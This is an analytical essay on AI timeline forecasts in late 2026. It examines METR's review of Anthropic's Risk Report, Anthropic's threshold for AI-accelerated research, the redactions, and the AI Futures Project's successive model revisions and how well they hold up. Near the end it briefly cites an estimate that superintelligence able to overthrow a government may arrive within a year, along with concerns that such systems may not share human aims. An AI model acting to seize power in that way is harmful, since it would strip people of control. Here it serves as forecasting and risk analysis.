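Someone with good reasons to be confident in a range of 1.15 to 1.3 should have changed their estimate only a little, since METR considered 1.3 quite possible. If forecasters who had given such ranges changed their estimates a lot, they were probably less sure than the ranges implied. In that case, their mistake was giving too narrow a range at first, and a large update could be reasonable.

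### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models reach certain levels of capability. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, the company must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

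Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the threshold for automated research as updated. The February report had focused on whether a model could replace a researcher, and METR (2026) had objected that this overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. A threshold based on the pace of progress addresses the objection, but it requires measuring that pace.

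Anthropic was less sure of the public August report's "not yet by a factor of 2" than the wording suggests. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests were close to saturation. Anthropic still thought the private report's central estimate, just below 2, was more likely to be too high than too low. But METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of that report's leading indicators and, according to Brinsa, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

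The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

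In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before offering shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concludes from METR's report and the policy's wording that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

The same numbers can support either conclusion about whether Anthropic has reached the policy's threshold. METR compared the current pace with a nineteen-month average that included a slow stretch, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace. If that pace was 10% above the average, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.7, and Anthropic is still below the threshold. But the policy also counts a pace that Anthropic only expects to reach, and AI need only be a plausible cause. METR's report easily establishes that AI is a plausible cause, but whether the pace is fast enough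 depends on differences much smaller than METR's uncertainty.

Anthropic has a policy that changes when the pace of progress reaches twice the old one, so the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters a lot to the company, even though it barely affects a timeline. Anthropic also collects the data and decides what to publish. Its plans to sell shares complicate its incentives, because investors may like fast progress but worry about the regulation and safety measures that could follow. Outsiders can't easily tell which way this would bias the company's wording.

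### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

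Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Economists need much the same quantities to model feedback. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A forecaster would want to know which bottlenecks METR considered and why it dismissed them, but Anthropic removed that analysis.

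The redactions make METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration harder to check than its finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Readers can compare METR's overall figure of about 2 for the pace with the index scores, which give 1.9. The public evidence for the 80% guess consists of the informal staff polls and a few remarks from interviews. That guess is the conclusion that shows whether feedback has begun, so a forecaster who uses it is mostly trusting METR.

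Readers have good reason to trust METR up to a point. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it publicly complained that readers had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, although it admits that criticising redactions could lead to it losing access in future. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. If all of it had been published, outside forecasters might still have disagreed about how much AI contributed to the faster progress.

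Information about compute could narrow the argument, but outsiders also have little of it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants to report publicly. To test Tadepalli's objection, the figures would need to separate experiments from other uses and go back to before October 2025.

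Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar access as a principle for legislation. More people could then check METR's judgment, but outside forecasters would gain little unless the evaluators could publish more than METR could.

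### What an outside forecaster can conclude

A forecaster can use the change of pace without deciding what caused it. If AGI was ten years away at the old pace, a lasting speedup by a factor of 2 would make it five years away. A factor of 1.4, the estimate with all developers included, would make it about seven, and METR's lowest and highest figures, 1.3 and 3, would make it 7.7 and 3.3. All of these calculations assume that progress on other abilities speeds up as much as progress on well-specified tasks has. Those using the higher figures also assume that Anthropic will stay ahead or that other companies will speed up too.

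The cause matters more for what happens next, and future scores will provide some evidence about it. The table compares the AECI gains under three simple possibilities.

| What happened after October 2025 | Gain over the next six months | Gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary jump, then the old pace | 7 points | 15 points |
| A lasting change to a new steady pace | 15 points | 29 points |
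| Feedback, with the pace doubling every year | 17 points | 42 points |

Six months of new scores would probably show whether the pace had fallen back to its old level. It would be hard to tell from them whether the pace was steady or doubling every year, because the two predictions differ by less than 3 points. METR's graph already contains two pairs of models, each probably an early and a late version of the same model, whose scores differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. Even if the pace were doubling every year, an outsider who relied on the index would need about a year to be reasonably sure that it was still rising, and by then it would have doubled.

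## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from AI 2027 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published, without waiting another year to see whether Anthropic's pace would keep rising. It used a model that includes the feedback from automated research. If human forecasts fail because they leave out this feedback, the group's forecasts should have held up better than most.

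The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group drew on forecasting models to write the scenario and has since revised or replaced those models several times.

### From automated coding to automated research

The AI Futures Project introduced its current model in December 2025. Roughly, it works like this:

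1. The forecaster projects how fast training compute, experiment compute and the human research workforce will grow.
2. AI's time horizon on coding tasks rises with effective compute. The forecaster picks the horizon that would make AI an Automated Coder (AC), meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Extending the trend to that horizon gives the effective compute that AC requires.
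3. On the way to AC, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, so researchers get through more experiments.
4. AI's research taste also improves with effective compute, and better taste means learning more from each experiment.
5. More and better experiments improve algorithms faster. Effective compute then grows faster, which brings every later milestone forward.
6. SAR arrives when AI's coding and taste together are worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI. The loop continues until TED-AI.

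The model uses the fixed projection of chip supply from step 1, so it leaves out the slower feedback through revenue and chips. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, shortens the gap between AC and TED-AI by hand to allow for this. In August 2026 the authors also added a delay they had overlooked, because a better algorithm doesn't speed anything up until somebody trains a model with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

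### Measured inputs and chosen ones

| Input | Values the authors used in 2026 | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the coding time horizon | Kokotajlo 4 months, Lifland 4.5 | METR's measurements |
| How much easier each doubling gets | Differs by author | Judgement |
| Time horizon needed for AC, at 80% success | Kokotajlo 1 year, previously 3 | Judgement |
| Present coding uplift | Kokotajlo 2 | Trials and surveys giving 1.04 to 4 |
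| Time for coding uplift, minus 1, to double | Kokotajlo 5 months | Anthropic staff surveys, colleagues' opinions |
| Coding uplift at AC | Kokotajlo 20 | Judgement |
| Yearly gain in AI's research taste at the 2025 pace, in standard deviations among human researchers | Lifland 2.3, Kokotajlo 3 | An unpublished evaluation, judgement |

Kokotajlo's first two changes in 2026 relied on both measurement and judgement. They shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the required time horizon from three years of work to one. In April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, which is 10.4 doublings short of a working year of about 2,000 hours. At four months per doubling, AI would reach a one-year horizon in autumn 2029. With the previous values, the date would have been autumn 2031. About three-quarters of that two-year difference comes from the shorter doubling time, which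 rests mostly on data. The rest comes from the shorter required horizon, which Kokotajlo chose after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same code and measurements, yet in December 2025 their median forecasts for AC were more than two years apart. The gap gives a fair idea of how much the model's output depends on the user's judgment.

### titotal's objection to the curve

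Kokotajlo's median for AC that April was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than equal doublings would give. The difference comes partly from feedback and partly from assuming that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before.

That second assumption was the main target of titotal's long critique of the AI 2027 timeline models in mid-2025. Suppose the next doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The time for $n$ doublings is then

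$$T = D\,\frac{1-0.9^{n}}{0.1}.$$

With $D = 4$, the 10.4 doublings take 27 months instead of 42. Infinitely many doublings take only 40 months, so AI would have an unlimited time horizon by August 2029 however short its horizon is now. If today's best models could manage only five-second tasks, equal doublings would delay AC by more than three years, but the bent curve would delay it by about nine months. titotal objected that the AI Futures Project had not justified such a curve with data or theory, and that the curve largely determined the forecast whatever AI could currently do.

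A forecaster can reasonably argue that the time-horizon trend will bend upward at some point. A system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate always stays finite. But this argument doesn't establish when the bend would begin or how sharp it would be.

Lifland checked a draft of the critique for errors and had already released a revised model that June. titotal thought the revision addressed some of the objections but not most of them. The December 2025 model was still sensitive to the same assumption. When a reader made every doubling equally hard, the model's forecast for AC moved to 2042.

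The most substantial reply came in August 2026, when the authors shifted most of their weight from time horizons to coding uplift. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If $U_0$ is the present uplift, $U_{AC}$ the uplift at AC and $D$ the doubling time, the wait is

$$t = D\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's values of 2, 20 and five months give a date 21 months away, in May 2028. If the present uplift is 1.2, the date moves to May 2029. If it is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported last spring, the date moves to September 2027. Varying the present uplift from 1.2 to 4 therefore changes the date by 20 months, whereas the choice of curve had moved AC by more than a decade. The method still relies on self-reports and on uplift continuing to double at the same rate.

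Lifland had also never fully trusted the older model. Its output for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond AC, was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for undiscovered errors.

### Five sets of forecasts

| Published | Milestone | Median date, unless stated otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo 2028, others from the late 2020s to the early 2030s |
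| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR | All authors: likely in 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the author |

Nobody on the team had a median forecast of 2027 when *AI 2027* came out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. The team kept the date because 2027 was still his most likely year, and suggested treating the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

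The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model. The AI Futures Project attributed much of this change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. Lifland's personal forecast moved less than the model's because it was already later than the previous model's.

By April the forecast dates were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites three new models that stayed on the fast time-horizon trend, and the success of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after release. Both authors' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August the dates moved only slightly. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of predicting AC, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly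 the same answer, and this made him somewhat more confident.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace predicted in the original scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But much of the 65% figure came from benchmark scores and data centre construction. They estimated that AI's uplift to research, the measure closest to feedback, was only 17% of the predicted level.

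Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The reversal came partly from real progress and partly from METR's access to data that outsiders had never seen. Adjusting the scenario based on the February figure would have moved it in the wrong direction.

### The November update

If AI caused 80% of the doubling at Anthropic, as METR guessed, and the causes multiply each other, AI's contribution is

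$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74,$$

and everything else contributes $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15. This agrees with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Crediting AI with 80% of the added pace instead would give 1.8, so the method matters little. METR's uncertainty matters much more. The low end of its range, 1.3, leaves only 1.2 for AI, and the high end, 3, gives 2.4.

A figure of 1.7 had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, so Lifland and colleagues re-estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

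| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
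| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives July or September, depending on how it treats uncertainty in its inputs. It assumes that automation won't raise the pace any further, so its early date mostly reflects the pace Anthropic has already reached. The index method gives July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, and December if the staff's self-reports are accurate. Davidson's model assumes an intelligence explosion, so it isn't evidence for or against one.

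The February date is the earliest because the model includes further acceleration and starts from better research taste. In a typical run that reaches 1.7, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. To see why SAR follows so quickly, suppose the best researchers are three standard deviations above the median. Kokotajlo's value has AI gaining three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, so AI would catch up with them in one such year. At twice that pace, it would take six months, from September 2026 to March 2027.

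Filtering the model's runs in this way can exaggerate how steeply progress is rising. If the model considers a result very unlikely, the runs that produce it will mostly be explosive ones. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because typical runs that reached 1.7 had grown faster than this requirement allowed. The model's structure may also be wrong. Suppose the forecasters were 90% sure of it in August, and a rival structure would have given the November result a 30% chance. The result should then have cut their confidence to about 55%, so the filtered date would deserve only slightly more than half the weight.

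The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and the two that use METR's estimate most directly would both give dates that are too early if METR has overestimated AI's share. In August three methods agreed on a date for AC, but within three months the forecasters thought all three had given too late a date.

### What the model missed

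Lifland and colleagues call their explanation of the error highly preliminary and reach no strong conclusions. One of their main candidate explanations is how the model handles coding just before full automation. The higher research taste in the filtered runs suggests a second. In August the author Brendan Halstead had pointed out that the group wasn't using taste as an indicator for its timelines, although early results from an unpublished evaluation put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. The group also hadn't updated its figures for compute and human labour since December.

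Either explanation makes the December 2025 revision look worse. The AI Futures Project had moved its model's date three to five years later, largely because it expected less help from partly automated research. METR then found such help, and more of it than the AI Futures Project had thought plausible.

Lifland and Halstead also adjusted for unknown model errors only by making their forecasts later. In August, Lifland moved AC later than the model's date. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60% and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%. A model can overlook things that speed progress up as well as obstacles, so a forecaster who is unsure of the model should usually widen the range at both ends. Taking probability away from the early years makes sense if the likely errors all come from overlooked obstacles.

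The opposite mistake remains possible. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the November model by splitting research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at full scale, which AI can practise because the large run shows whether it chose well. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the group's rate, and in February 2029 if the second improves only a sixth as fast. Nobody has measured that second rate well enough to choose between the dates. Even this very pessimistic assumption delays TED-AI by only 20 months, because in the model faster research makes up for much of the slower learning.

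### Testing forecasters by their revisions

AGI forecasts can't be scored against outcomes yet, but their revisions offer a partial test. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month already has a reason to raise it now, so a sound forecaster's revisions should have no predictable direction. This applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as SAR before 2028, but not to the median arrival date. Someone who thinks SAR has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, will correctly push their median back by a year for every year that passes without it.

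The AI Futures Project passes the crude version of this test, since its forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median moved later before April 2025, the December 2025 model moved the dates later again, and the next three revisions moved them earlier. In the subtitle of the April update, the group reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. With so few revisions, though, a strong bias could easily go unnoticed, and three moves in the same direction could mean that the group is reacting too slowly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that forecasters in general react too slowly, and thinks many of November's changes should have been made months earlier.

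The size of the revisions is more troubling. If a forecaster's changes are unpredictable, their squares should add up, on average, to

$$p(1-p)$$

by the time the event is settled, where $p$ is the starting probability. Suppose an author gave SAR before 2028 a 15% chance in August and 60% in November. The expected total is 0.13, but that single change contributes 0.20. In three months the author would have used up more than all the movement a calibrated forecaster should expect over the whole life of the forecast. One such jump can be bad luck. A jump of several years in one direction followed within a year by another of similar size in the other suggests that the ranges were too narrow throughout.

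On short-range questions, the group compares well with forecasters who gave less weight to AI speeding up AI research. If reality moved at 65% to 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario was too fast by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. FrontierMath scores rose more than four times as fast as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected. The comparison is loose because the measures differ and *AI 2027* presented its scenario as a fast case. Still, it suggests that taking this feedback seriously needn't make short-range forecasts less accurate than ignoring it.

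A model with feedback also helps its users know what to look for. Lifland and colleagues could turn METR's finding into new dates within days because their model could already take it as an input. But in August they couldn't use the model to find out how strong the feedback was. The model's usefulness depended on that strength, which only a few companies could measure, and Lifland and colleagues had been too confident in their guess.

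### Who moved in November, and who didn't

Other forecasters changed their minds in the same few weeks. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said earlier this year that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

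Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project, but not as far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

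These opinions aren't independent. Most of the forecasters were responding to the same report about one company. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working through much of the essay with him, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her analysis of METR's findings. Patel had other reasons too, mainly AI's rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. But a reader who treats each new forecast as separate confirmation will count much of the same evidence several times.

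Several people were not persuaded. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who discussed the question with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Their medians are much further apart than one would expect from those probabilities. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year. Both think even a 20% chance is high enough that society needs a serious plan. Tadepalli doesn't think superintelligence in 2027 is likely, partly because METR's evidence concerns AI research and not the data that other fields may require.

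*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the time-horizon trend itself. Naam uses reports from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI to estimate the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times his estimate from OpenAI's report and 41 times his estimate from Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times either estimate.

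A fixed gap of this kind would only delay the milestones. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months each it would add 20 months to a forecast based on time horizons. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, no fixed correction will be enough. The objection weakens the 2025 forecasts more than the November ones, which rely mainly on the pace of progress and on uplift. It would also weaken the November forecasts if the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index exaggerate progress on real work in the same way.

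### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

All of the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters only settled on this kind of condition in August, when they realised that their documentation implied an allowance for non-technical delays, while some of them had been assuming none. Some of the changes between earlier forecasts could therefore have come from forecasters answering slightly different questions.

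The condition can change the headline. Suppose an author gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall probability is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45,$$

so an event that is "likely" under the condition is slightly unlikely overall. News reports that leave out the condition turn the first number into a prediction the author never made.

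The forecasters are also trying to make the condition false. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think that companies are not on track to make a SAR share human aims and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Christiano wants the laboratories to stop improving algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If short timelines persuade companies or governments to act, the forecasts will have helped prevent what they describe. They could also speed it up by convincing a company that it must hurry to stay ahead of its rivals.

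People who want a pause have a motive to publish early dates, which is a reason to check their work closely. But in December 2025 the AI Futures Project published much later dates even though they weakened its case for urgency, which is some evidence against this bias.

A slowdown would make the forecasts hard to score. If companies agreed to one in March 2027 and no SAR appeared that year, Kokotajlo could say that it would otherwise have arrived, and Erdil could say that it was never close. The filtered model's median date, February 2027, is soon enough to allow an early test. Because it is a median, missing it by a few weeks would mean little, but if the summer passed with neither SAR nor a slowdown, that would be real evidence that the model had overestimated the feedback. Erdil has also made predictions for 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and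 control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
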